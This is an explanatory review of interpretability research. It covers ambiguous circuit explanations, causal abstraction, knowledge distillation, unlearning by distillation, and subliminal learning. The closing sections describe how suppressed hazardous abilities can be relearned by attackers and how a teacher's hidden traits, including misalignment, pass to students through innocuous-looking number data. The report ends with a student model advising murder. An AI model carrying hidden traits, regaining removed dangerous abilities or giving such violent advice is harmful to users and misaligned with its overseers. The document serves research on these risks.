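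The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing the parents of each new generation. One lineage produced a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues started a second network with the same architecture from random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull, and the two pictures look the same.

In the Picbreeder network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, the hidden neurons form an irregular patchwork, and symmetry appears only in the output. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity with several separate mechanisms, and entangled because mechanisms that should be independent affect each other.

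They exposed the difference by varying one weight at a time and redrawing the picture. Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network might open the skull's mouth or make it wink, whereas changing one in the trained network distorted the skull and nearly always broke its symmetry.

A simpler function shows why this happens. One network computes w·|x|, and another computes w₁·ReLU(x) + w₂·ReLU(−x). If all three weights are 1, both output |x|. Changing w to 2 gives 2|x|, which is still symmetric. Changing w₁ to 2 doubles the output only for positive x, because the second network represents the two sides separately.

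Kumar and colleagues chose which weight changes to illustrate, but published all of them. To check whether the difference depended on changing one weight at a time, they also changed the weights in random directions, and the difference remained. They found similar results with two more pictures and with networks that used ReLU neurons. They suspect that the order of learning matters, since the skull's ancestors in Picbreeder were symmetric long before they looked like skulls.

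They infer that large language models may also be fractured, and that this could impair their ability to generalise, create and keep learning. In one example, GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but answered 10 every time for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. They conclude that GPT-3 used different mechanisms for the same sum.

GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. Kumar and colleagues point out that a better model might have unified its mechanisms or might only have covered more cases, as the trained skull network covers every pixel. Success on such questions therefore cannot show whether a model's mechanisms are unified. Failure cannot show this either, because a model could fail to count birds for other reasons, such as an irrelevant association with one of the words. Kumar and colleagues present the idea as a hypothesis and allow that training on more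 varied data might produce unified representations. The skull experiment shows that identical behaviour can come from unified or non-unified mechanisms, but not which kind is typical of language models.

Schiffman's results do not rule out fracture, because a language model could have a compact core in a late layer that several unrelated mechanisms feed into. The trained skull network is similar in that symmetry is missing from its hidden layers but present in its output. One could test for this in a language model by extracting a core from prompts about pencils and checking whether changing it also changes the answers about chickens.

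### Different dynamics in recurrent networks

Recurrent networks also vary in how they solve a task. Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026), in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, trained 20 networks to switch between four rhythms, from about 4 to 50 cycles per second. The training rewarded only the right rhythm in the neurons' average activity. The networks switched rhythm in three ways: different neurons became active, overall activity shifted, or the neurons' relative timing changed so that some rhythms cancelled in the average. The mechanism for a given pair of rhythms varied from run to run, but in all 20 networks the slowest rhythm relied on a distinct population of neurons.

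Other tasks seem to produce the same solution every time. In one, a network receives two noisy signals and has to add up whichever one a cue indicates. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 40 networks on this task, using ten random starts for each of four sizes of initial weights. Every network stored the running total in line attractors, one for each signal.

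Qian and Pehlevan then trained a new network with an extra penalty that grew the better its activity predicted an earlier network's activity. They left out the part of the activity that determines the output, since it must match in any two networks that solve the task. The new network also learned the task, but its activity oscillated and it did not use line attractors to remember the total. On some tasks, solutions found this way did better than the usual ones under conditions not covered in training.

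The task therefore allowed other solutions, and the first 40 networks agreed because of how they were trained. The same could be true of the hundreds of modular addition networks that share a disc. Agreement between separately trained networks is good evidence about what another network will do if it is trained similarly, but weaker evidence if it is trained differently.

Two other studies fit this pattern. *Back to the Continuous Attractor* (2024) reports that varied networks remembering a position on a circle all contained a set of slowly changing states, so they were alike at a coarse level. *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (2026) uses a mathematical model of remembering a stimulus to show that small weights favour a single pattern of connections that sustains the memory, whereas low activity favours many patterns that briefly amplify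 it. A student trained to match a teacher's recall could therefore learn a different mechanism if its training penalised activity and the teacher's had penalised weights.

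## Does full access to one network single out one explanation?

Researchers disagreed about how networks combine card shuffles even though they could read every weight. An explanation of how a network works must name an algorithm and identify the parts of the network that carry out its steps. Several explanations can pass the same tests, even when the network is small enough to check every possibility.

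### Two ways to search

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, divide interpretability research into two strategies. In the first, where-then-what, researchers look for a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour, then work out what each of its neurons computes. They judge the circuit by its error, the share of inputs on which the circuit alone gives a different answer from the full network. The interpretation must also be consistent, so each neuron's meaning must follow from the meanings of the neurons that feed into it.

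The other strategy, what-then-where, starts with a proposed algorithm and looks for its intermediate values in the network's activations. Researchers test for a match with an interchange intervention. They run the network on a source input and record the activations that supposedly hold one of these values. They then run it on a base input, overwriting those activations with the recorded ones. They make the same swap in the algorithm and compare the two outputs. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of base and source pairs for which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

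We can try this on the counting network, which computes XOR as ReLU(a + b) − 2 × ReLU(a + b − 1). We treat any output above 0.5 as 1 and any other output as 0. We suppose that the first neuron holds "a OR b" and the second holds "a AND b", as in the exclusion circuit. With 01 as the base and 11 as the source, swapping the AND value makes the algorithm compute 1 AND NOT 1, which is 0. In the network, the first neuron stays at 1 and the second changes to 1, so the output is 1 − 2 = −1, which counts as 0. The algorithm and the network agree on all 16 pairs of inputs, whichever value we swap, so the IIA is 1.

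The case circuit fails the same test. It computes an intermediate value, "a AND NOT b", that is 1 for the input 10 and 0 for 01, but the counting network has the same hidden activations for both inputs. If the network implemented the circuit, swapping the activations for this value from 10 into the base 00 would give 1, and swapping them from 01 would give 0. Because the activations are identical, the network gives the same output both times. Interchange interventions can therefore rule out some algorithms.

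### Counting the explanations of small networks

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons on XOR, then searched it exhaustively and found 85 circuits with zero error. These had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. They also tested just two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways of placing them in the network with a perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm.

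The numbers are large partly because reading a neuron as a logic gate requires a threshold above which its activation counts as 1. The first neuron of the counting network outputs 0, 1 or 2, so a threshold of 0.5 makes it OR and a threshold of 1.5 makes it AND. Only the first reading is consistent here, because the other neuron is also AND and two ANDs cannot distinguish 00 from 01. Larger networks allow more readings. Méloux and colleagues list 24 interpretations of a single circuit in another XOR network. In half of them, one neuron computes NOT (a AND b) and its neighbour computes NOT (a OR b), and in the other half they swap roles.

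The totals probably overstate how much the explanations disagree. In that second network, Méloux and colleagues tested 56 formulas for XOR and found perfect placements for four. All four are built from "a AND b" and "a OR b" or their negations, so they are variants of the exclusion circuit, and the case circuit is not among them. Two of the formulas,

- NOT (a AND b) AND (a OR b)
- NOT ((a AND b) OR NOT (a OR b))

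are the same by an elementary law of logic, and their placements use the same neurons.

Some of the ambiguity about circuits may also come from redundancy. Suppose a network contains both the counting network and the difference network and outputs the average of their results. If any output above 0.25 counts as 1, deleting either half leaves a circuit with zero error. The full network uses both halves, so neither half alone is its mechanism. Zero error shows that a circuit is enough to produce the behaviour, but the network may also rely on other parts.

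The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements of algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. These figures leave out networks in which the search found nothing. Among the rest, no network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect placement. The true numbers of interpreted circuits are higher, because the search covered only circuits that omit more than 30% of the network.

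Learning several tasks had the opposite effect. Méloux and colleagues trained networks with three neurons per hidden layer on up to six logic gates at once. The number of explanations per gate fell as the number of gates rose to four, and did not change significantly after that. They had expected a fall, because a network with more to learn has less spare capacity for each task. This gives some reason to hope that language models, which learn many tasks, allow fewer explanations than their size suggests.

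Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, with final layers narrow enough to search exhaustively. Those layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers can continue into each of these, so the whole network has at least 3,209 if the earlier layers contain one. The part they searched was again tiny, so the experiment shows only that a larger network can contain a small ambiguous one. They accept that toy networks may be a poor guide to language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should show why.

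### Does it matter if the explanation is not unique?

One reply is that several explanations can be acceptable at once, because an explanation only has to let us predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously but also consider stricter criteria for people who want a single answer. Preferring the smallest circuit does not help much, since it seems arbitrary to reject a very different explanation for having one more neuron. Causal abstraction, the theory behind interchange interventions, offers a better criterion. Under it, an explanation must account for every part of the network and give a causal reason for leaving any part out. In the averaged XOR network, this would rule out both halves as complete explanations, because deleting either one reduces the output from 1 to 0.5.

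Evidence from language models suggests that some rival circuits are interchangeable. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to continue a repeated sequence, such as by predicting D after "A B C D … A B C". They varied how common the tokens were and extracted each circuit by repeatedly deleting the connections that mattered least.

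Makou and colleagues found that the circuits for rare and common tokens contained different connections, but connections found with one kind of token also helped with other kinds. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most of the token groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated extractions with the same kind of token gave different circuits. The researchers conclude that the method picks one of many equivalent circuits. To check that their tests could detect a real difference in mechanism, they trained small transformers to copy under one cue and recall memorised pairs under another, and the tests found two mechanisms.

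However, rival circuits are not always equivalent. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) finds that circuits obtained through different but defensible analysis choices are not functionally interchangeable. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), circuits from variants of one task sometimes shared few connections and worked poorly on each other's examples, which suggests that a model can use several mechanisms for what we call one task. A difference in structure is therefore weak evidence for or against equivalence until someone tests whether each circuit can replace the other.

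The explanation also depends on the level of detail. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole components, such as attention heads, are similar across examples of a task but not specific to that task, while circuits made of individual neurons are specific to a task but vary from example to example.

Another exhaustive search, in language models with one to two billion parameters, shows how easily one can overrate a particular group of neurons. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) used questions that take two steps. For example, a question about *The Lion King* has the final answer Scar but first requires the intermediate answer Simba. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question that asks only for the intermediate answer. This made the model prefer the intermediate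 answer in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing 12 random neurons never did.

Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. Often a few neurons were enough to change the answer, and sometimes a single one was. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had lower confidence in its original answer, but in only 4 of the 13 where it had higher confidence. This link is tentative because Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results.

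In a separate experiment on capital cities, two interventions on the same 12 selected neurons pointed to different conclusions. Setting the neurons to zero cut the right answer's lead by 27%, while giving them the values they had for other cities made almost no difference. The neurons were nearly constant across questions, so the model depended on their signal but got nothing specific to the question from it. The first result alone might have suggested that the neurons store facts about the city.

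### When any algorithm fits any network

In the XOR example, we swapped the values of whole neurons. Trained networks usually spread a value across many neurons, so researchers first apply an invertible alignment map to a layer's activations, then swap some of the new coordinates and undo the map. The map is usually linear, often a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity.

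Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction the test becomes trivial. If any invertible map is allowed, every algorithm for a task has a perfect alignment with every network that meets five conditions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text and digital images.
2. Every layer gives different activations to different inputs.
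3. In every layer, each possible output results from some setting of the activations.
4. The network has enough neurons in the right order to hold the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

The theorem holds because swapping usually produces combinations of values that no ordinary input would produce. An unrestricted map can send each of these combinations to activations that make the network give the output the algorithm predicts. The map then works like a lookup table and carries out the algorithm in place of the network. The fifth condition is needed because swapping an input with itself changes nothing, so the network's own answer has to be right.

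The counting network fails the second condition for 01 and 10, so no map, however complicated, can align it with the case circuit. The averaged network contains both pairs of neurons and meets the condition, because it gives all four inputs different activations. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost certainly meet it too, if we ignore rounding.

They tested how easy such maps are to find in practice. One task was to decide whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, with both pairs equal or both unequal. The obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the results. With linear maps, it fitted the early layers of a trained network much better than the third. With non-linear maps, it fitted every layer almost perfectly, so the apparent evidence about where the algorithm runs disappeared. Even in an untrained network, IIA was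 above 80%.

In the other task, which Schiffman also used, the model must work out who receives something. Sutter and colleagues tried to align an algorithm for it with Pythia models of 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest models had learned the task, yet non-linear maps achieved a perfect IIA on untrained models of every size. This goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. On the matching task, however, IIA stayed at about 50% with every kind of map for an algorithm that copies the first object and then does everything else in one step. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their non-linear maps were too small to find the alignment.

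The test becomes informative again if the maps must be linear. The largest Pythia model started to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. The most complex non-linear map had a nearly perfect IIA from the start, but the linear map's IIA rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy. The linear map's IIA sometimes exceeded that accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task itself. A good score also doesn't establish where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this can remain unknown even when the network and the algorithm agree under all corresponding interventions.

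A linear search can, however, miss a value that the network stores non-linearly, and some small recurrent networks do store information this way. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) say they know of no pretrained large language model in which researchers have found a causal variable stored non-linearly, but the usual methods would be unlikely to find one.

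Geiger and colleagues point out that philosophers have met this problem before. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if we may match physical states to computational states however we like, almost any object implements almost any computation. Geiger and colleagues similarly accept that a network implements, in a minimal sense, every algorithm that some map aligns with it, because the map gives control over the network's outputs. But such an explanation may be poor, since we usually want to predict what a network will do with inputs we have not tried.

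For example, suppose a child can do the matching task with shapes and faces. If the child compares each pair and then compares the results, we should expect success with arrows too, provided that arrows feed into the same internal comparison. A map that works like a lookup table has no entry for arrows, so we can't use it to predict how the child will do with them.

This suggests testing a map on unfamiliar inputs instead of deciding in advance which maps to allow. When Sutter and colleagues fitted the map on some names and tested it on others, IIA was low. That supports Geiger and colleagues' reply, but the new inputs have to differ enough from the old ones. The non-linear maps had worked on unseen sentences with familiar names, even in untrained models, and Sutter and colleagues do not know why. How different the inputs should be depends on which predictions one wants to make.

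### Comparing two models without interpreting either

It may be easier to find out whether two models share an explanation than to find the explanation itself. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Since nobody can list all these networks, their method uses a sample of them:

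1. Find components of each model that do not affect its behaviour on the task.
2. Alter some of these components to make variants, which should still have the same interpretation as the original.
3. Measure how well a linear map can turn one network's representations into another's. Check whether each model is closer to its own variant or to the other model.
4. Repeat this many times in both directions.

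If models A and B share an interpretation, B is effectively another variant of A, so A should be closer to its own variant than to B only about half the time. If their interpretations differ, A should nearly always be closer to its own variant. The score, called congruity, is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

Sun and Toneva first tried the method on transformers whose algorithms they had written. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list, and two looked for duplicates by counting. Across 100 variants of each algorithm, the method gave high scores to pairs of transformers that used the same algorithm. Pairs that used different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average, while pairs that combined a sorting algorithm with a counting algorithm averaged only 0.01, so the score also reflects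 how closely two algorithms are related.

They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task of working out who receives something. Earlier studies had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. The scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If such scores are reliable, researchers could study a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and apply the results to one with 2.8 billion.

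This second experiment is weaker evidence than the first. Models in one family also have similar architectures and training data, which could explain why their representations are alike. Two pairs from different families had higher scores than expected, and Sun and Toneva only speculate about the cause.

They also prove bounds that relate the similarity of representations to the similarity of interpretations. If two models' representations differ a lot, their interpretations must differ too, provided that small changes in a circuit cause only small changes in its representations. The converse requires the interpretations to be specific. For example, "it computes XOR" describes every XOR network, so two models that fit this description could still work very differently. The bounds also assume that the representations capture the relevant parts of the circuits and relate roughly linearly to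 the outputs.

The method takes less preparation than a full interpretation because it only requires finding components that do not matter. But the choice of components to alter determines how detailed the comparison is, and there is little research on how to choose them. A high congruity score also does not show what the shared algorithm is, so someone still has to interpret one of the models.

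## Does a distilled student keep its teacher's circuits and hidden abilities?

A distilled language model learns from its teacher's outputs, so its training doesn't directly require it to use the teacher's circuits. Researchers have recently started to compare the internals of students and teachers. How much a student shares with its teacher seems to depend heavily on the student's initial weights.

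### Learning from probabilities or from text

In the most informative kind of distillation, the student sees the teacher's probability for every possible next token. These probabilities come from the teacher's scores z₁, z₂, …, divided by a number T called the temperature:

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ/T) / Σₖ exp(zₖ/T)

The student's scores give probabilities qⱼ in the same way, and training minimises

loss = T² Σⱼ pⱼ log(pⱼ/qⱼ)

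averaged over the training texts. The sum is the KL divergence, and the factor T² keeps the weight updates at roughly the same size when T changes.

A higher temperature gives unlikely outputs more influence. If the scores are 6, 2 and 0, the probabilities are 98%, 1.8% and 0.2% at T = 1, but 63%, 23% and 14% at T = 4. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues point out that at very high temperatures, minimising this loss is almost the same as minimising the squared differences between the teacher's and student's scores. In Nielsen and colleagues' experiment with images of birds, students that matched scores also had last-layer representations much closer to the teacher's.

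If only the teacher's text is available, a student can be trained to minimise −log q for each token the teacher produced. With unlimited samples from every context, this would lead to the same student as matching the probabilities at T = 1. But a training text normally contains one sample per context, and each sample reveals very little. In the example above, the teacher nearly always produces the first option, so a sample carries about 0.15 bits on average. Estimating the probability of the least likely option to within a tenth of its value would take about 40,000 samples from the same context. The full probabilities include that value exactly, as well as the probability of every other token in the vocabulary.

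### How closely do students match their teachers?

Even students trained on the teacher's full probabilities often fail to reproduce them. Stanton and colleagues trained image classifiers to copy teachers with the same architecture, so a perfect copy was possible. They measured agreement, the share of images for which both networks rank the same class first. A small network trained on handwritten characters agreed with its teacher on over 99% of test images. For a larger network trained on the photographs of CIFAR-100, agreement stayed below 80% even after the researchers added many synthetic training images.

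Students also disagreed with their teachers on the images used for distillation, so limited coverage was not the main problem. In a simplified experiment, agreement on those images was 79% after 300 passes through the data and only 83% after 5,000. Stanton and colleagues then started students from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. Agreement rose to nearly 100% when the teacher's share was 37.5% or more, but students got stuck at lower agreement when it was 25% or less. So a closely matching solution existed, but training could not find it from a distant starting point, much as in Barbier and colleagues' simulations. Agreement on test images was about 77% whether or not the student started from the same random weights as the teacher.

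Agreement can also make a student look more faithful than it is, because any two accurate classifiers agree wherever both are right. Stanton and colleagues found that students trained to copy one teacher often agreed with another teacher almost as much as that teacher's own students did.

Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) examines networks that classify jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. In all 30 teacher-student pairs, the distilled student repeated more of its teacher's mistakes than the same student trained without a teacher. When two teachers disagreed about a background jet, a student was more likely to accept the jet if its own teacher did. Students therefore pick up something specific to their teacher, even if they copy it imperfectly. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*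 (2025) finds that the students that benefit most from distillation tend to agree most with their teachers, although agreement never reaches 100%.

A language model trained on a teacher's text can resemble the teacher in style without matching its abilities. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned open models on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly conversations with ChatGPT. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the students did no better than before fine-tuning, and sometimes worse. They had learned to write confident, well-organised answers that were often wrong. Narrow imitation worked much better. Training on about 6,000 synthetic questions and answers in the style of one factual benchmark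 brought a student's accuracy on that benchmark close to ChatGPT's.

More recent students match their teachers' answers more closely on some tasks. In *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) distilled students with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They compared training on the teacher's text, matching its probabilities, and on-policy distillation, in which the teacher also supplies probabilities for text the student wrote. On one set of simple arithmetic problems, small students gave the same answer as a 14-billion-parameter teacher up to 94.5% of the time. But students that agreed more with their teachers were not generally more accurate, and on these problems they tended to be less accurate.

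Ramesh and colleagues also found almost no relationship between a student's accuracy and how closely its written reasoning resembled the teacher's. They conclude that distillation can improve answers without preserving the teacher's way of reasoning. This result is weak evidence about mechanism, because their measures compare the wording and general meaning of the written reasoning, which may not reflect what a model computes.

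Other behaviour also transfers unevenly. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compares a coding agent with its teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The student used the teacher's full range of actions, but its successful runs shared only 20% of the teacher's tool signatures, compared with 19% in its failed runs. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) reports that compression can change a model's social biases without affecting its scores on standard tests.

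### What happened to GPT-2's circuit

Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, compared the 12-layer GPT-2 with its six-layer student, DistilGPT2. In the main task, the models had to continue a sequence of numbers mixed in with other words, as in "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2." They measured each model's lead, which is the score of the correct next number minus the score of the last number given.

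To find the circuits, Haskins and Adams ablated one attention head or feedforward layer at a time, replacing its activations with averages from scrambled prompts. They kept every component whose ablation cut the lead by at least 20%. They matched heads across the two models by the tokens they attended to, and checked the heads' roles by restoring their normal activations in scrambled prompts. For feedforward layers, they compared the three directions in which the activations varied most.

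The student kept three of the teacher's important attention heads. The first detects the numbers, the second moves information about them to the end of the prompt, and the third works out which number comes next. One of the student's feedforward layers appears to combine two of the teacher's, and its similarity to them is 0.63 and 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1. The student has no counterpart to an early head that mainly keeps track of the previous number, or to a feedforward layer that pushed the teacher towards wrongly repeating the last number.

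| Ablated head | Change in GPT-2's lead | Change in DistilGPT2's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks the previous number | −28% | No such head |
| Detects numbers | −33% | −88% |
| Moves numbers to the end | −42% | −73% |
| Finds the next number | −35% | −78% |

Haskins and Adams attribute the larger losses to a lack of backup heads in the student. Part of the difference arises because the student started with a smaller lead than the teacher (3.8 against 6.1). In units of score, ablating the head that moves numbers causes about the same loss in both models (2.7 and 2.5). Ablating the head that detects numbers still causes a much larger loss in the student (3.3) than in the teacher (2.0).

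On average, ablating one component reduced GPT-2's lead by 3% and DistilGPT2's by 12%. The pattern was similar in two other pairs. The average reduction was 6% for BERT and 17% for DistilBERT, and 0.8% for Llama-3.1-8B and 2.2% for its 4-billion-parameter student Minitron. Each student has half as many layers as its teacher, so the average reduction should double if both models spread the work evenly. It more than doubled in every pair, but the confidence intervals for the BERT and Llama pairs include a doubling. Haskins and Adams suggest that students with fewer backups could also cope less well with unusual inputs, but these experiments measure robustness to internal damage, so that needs a separate test.

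The surviving heads may come from the teacher's weights rather than its outputs. The three heads are numbered 4, 11 and 1 within their layers in both models. The order of heads within a layer doesn't affect what a model computes, so a student that started from random weights would match all three numbers by chance only about once in 1,700 times. DistilGPT2 probably started with some of GPT-2's own layers. Minitron did start with its teacher's layers, because its developers made it by removing half of Llama's layers and training the rest to match Llama's outputs. The shared circuits are therefore little evidence that a student could rebuild them from outputs alone.

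Haskins and Adams also propose an alignment score that doesn't require examining each component by hand. It pairs each of the teacher's components with the most similar one in the student, then averages how similar they are and how closely their importance matches. GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 scored 0.95 on the number task and 0.94 on a version with words such as "four" and "five", even though DistilGPT2 usually gave the wrong answer a higher probability than the right one on the word version. A high score therefore does not guarantee that the student has a working copy of the teacher's mechanism.

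### Adding the circuit to the training objective

If engineers want a student to use a particular circuit, they can train it to do so. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025), in *Circuit Distillation*, add a second term to the usual loss:

loss = output loss + λ Σ (1 − CKA)

The sum covers pairs of heads, one in the student and one in the teacher. CKA is centred kernel alignment, which equals 1 when the two heads' activations have the same pattern of similarities across inputs. λ weights the second term, and Wadhwa and colleagues set it to 0.5. They paired heads whose removal had similar effects on accuracy, and trained only the heads in the student's circuit, between 11% and 15% of its heads.

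They chose two tasks whose circuits earlier researchers had studied. One is remembering where objects are, as in "The coin is in Box B, the apple is in Box F. Box B contains the". The other is tracking what people believe. For example, if someone puts a book in a drawer and leaves, and a friend then moves it to a shelf, the model should answer that the first person still expects to find it in the drawer. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3 models, with a 3-billion-parameter student and an 8-billion-parameter teacher.

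| Model | Objects | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 72% | 58% |
| Student trained on the teacher's answers | 78% | 63% |
| Student trained on the teacher's full probabilities | 78% | 63% |
| Student trained on answers and matched heads | 82% | 65% |
| Student trained on answers and randomly paired heads | 63% | 49% |
| Teacher | 85% | 76% |

Training the student to match the teacher's circuit beat training on outputs alone by four points on the first task and two on the second, gains that are modest but statistically significant. Pairing heads at random made the student worse than it was before distillation, so the benefit depends on matching the right heads. The student trained to match full probabilities did no better than the one trained on answers, even though it received much more information per token.

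Wadhwa and colleagues also tested the object circuit on its own by ablating every other attention head. Training the whole student on the teacher's answers raised the student's accuracy from 72% to 78%, but the accuracy of the circuit alone rose only from 70% to 71%, so most of the improvement seems to have come from other parts of the network. With the extra loss term, the circuit alone reached 79%.

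Wadhwa and colleagues looked more closely at a student with 1 billion parameters. Ordinary training on answers raised the average CKA between matched heads only from 0.37 to 0.41, while circuit distillation, which adds the extra term, raised it to 0.71. The extra term rewards this similarity directly, so the larger increase is unsurprising and two other measurements are more informative. The share of attention that three of the student's heads placed on the correct object rose from 37% to 44% with ordinary training and to 56% with circuit distillation. They also ranked the heads in each model by how much they affected the answer. The correlation between the student's ranking and the teacher's rose from 0.18 to 0.27 with ordinary training and to 0.55 with circuit distillation.

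A correlation of 0.55 means that even this student only partly shares the teacher's mechanism. The method also requires access to the teacher's activations, a known circuit, and a student that can already do the task to some extent.

### Leaving an unwanted ability behind

Sometimes it is useful for a student not to copy its teacher's internals. For example, developers may want to remove a dangerous ability from a model, a process called unlearning. The usual methods train the model to stop showing the ability, but a little further training on the unwanted material often brings it back.

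In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether perfect outputs would solve this problem. They trained a 100-million-parameter language model on English and Korean, with Korean as the ability to remove, and a 300-million-parameter model on arithmetic, with multiplication and division as the abilities to remove. For each model, they also trained an oracle, which had the same architecture but had never seen the unwanted material.

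They then trained two students to match each oracle's probabilities on both the wanted and the unwanted material. One student started as the full model, with the unwanted ability, and the other started from random weights. Both ended up matching the oracle almost exactly. To look for hidden abilities, Lee and colleagues trained the students and the oracle on the unwanted material for 500 steps. They tried ten learning rates and recorded the best performance an attacker could have achieved at each point.

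The student that started as a copy of the full model relearned the ability quickly, while the one that started from random weights relearned it about as slowly as the oracle. All three networks had nearly the same outputs before this test, so comparing those outputs would not have revealed the difference. Ger and Barak's recurrent networks also had identical outputs but learned a new task differently.

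Developers who want to remove an ability usually don't have an oracle, so Lee and colleagues replaced it with a model trained by ordinary unlearning. The method that worked best in arithmetic trains the model to give every token equal probability on the unwanted material. This cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 86.75% to 1.25%, and accuracy on addition and subtraction from 87.5% to 79.5%. They then trained a student with random initial weights to match the suppressed model's probabilities on the original training texts.

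The student relearned multiplication and division much more slowly than the suppressed model did. The results were similar for Korean, and in some cases the student was almost as resistant to relearning as a model trained on filtered data. Distillation helped less in arithmetic after another unlearning method, which had left the model with 6.8% accuracy on the unwanted problems and reduced its accuracy on the wanted ones to 62%.

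A simplified example shows why starting the student from random weights helps. Suppose a model computes f(x) + c·h(x), where h does the multiplication and c is a single weight. Unlearning sets c to 0, so the model outputs f(x) but still contains the components that compute h. An attacker only has to restore c. A student that starts from random weights can learn f from these outputs, but they contain no information about h, so the attacker would have to teach it multiplication from the beginning.

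Training a student from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it by distillation. They call this method UNDO. The student starts from the weights

θ = (1 − α)θₛ + αβN

where θₛ are the suppressed model's weights, N is random noise and β sets its size. A larger α erases more of the original weights, which makes relearning slower but the repair more costly. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as resistant to relearning as a model trained from scratch on filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data. Stanton and colleagues had mixed a teacher's weights with random ones for the opposite purpose, since keeping enough of the teacher's weights gave them a faithful copy.

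The results were weaker for a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, from which Lee and colleagues tried to remove hazardous knowledge about biology and cybersecurity. UNDO slowed relearning, but accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell by about five percentage points, and other methods had a similar trade-off. With more noise (α = 0.6), accuracy on that test fell to 25%, which is no better than guessing. Lee and colleagues used only 0.015% as much text as the model was originally trained on, and they expect developers with more data and computing power to get better results.

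The same process could also remove a useful safeguard. If the safeguard affects the teacher's outputs only on prompts that are missing from the distillation data, distillation would not teach it to a fresh student. But a student that shares the teacher's initialisation can pick up other traits from the teacher's outputs, even when those outputs seem unrelated to the traits.

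## When does a student inherit traits that its training data do not show?

A student can acquire traits from its teacher that a reader would not find in the training data. Alex Cloud and colleagues named this subliminal learning in a 2025 preprint, which *Nature* published in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. The effect is usually strongest when teacher and student start from the same weights.

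### A preference hidden in numbers

In the main experiment, Cloud and colleagues told OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned another copy of the model on those numbers. According to Nature Asia's press release *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time. Students whose teacher had no favourite named the same animal or tree 12% of the time. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers.

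Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Give the teacher a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation, telling it to love an animal. Then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. Discard every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. Fine-tune the student on the remaining answers without the animal prompt.
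4. Ask the student about its favourite animal.

The method can also transmit harmful behaviour. Cloud and colleagues trained a student on numbers generated by a misaligned teacher, after removing numbers with negative associations. When a user complained about their husband, the student recommended murdering him in his sleep, according to Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*.

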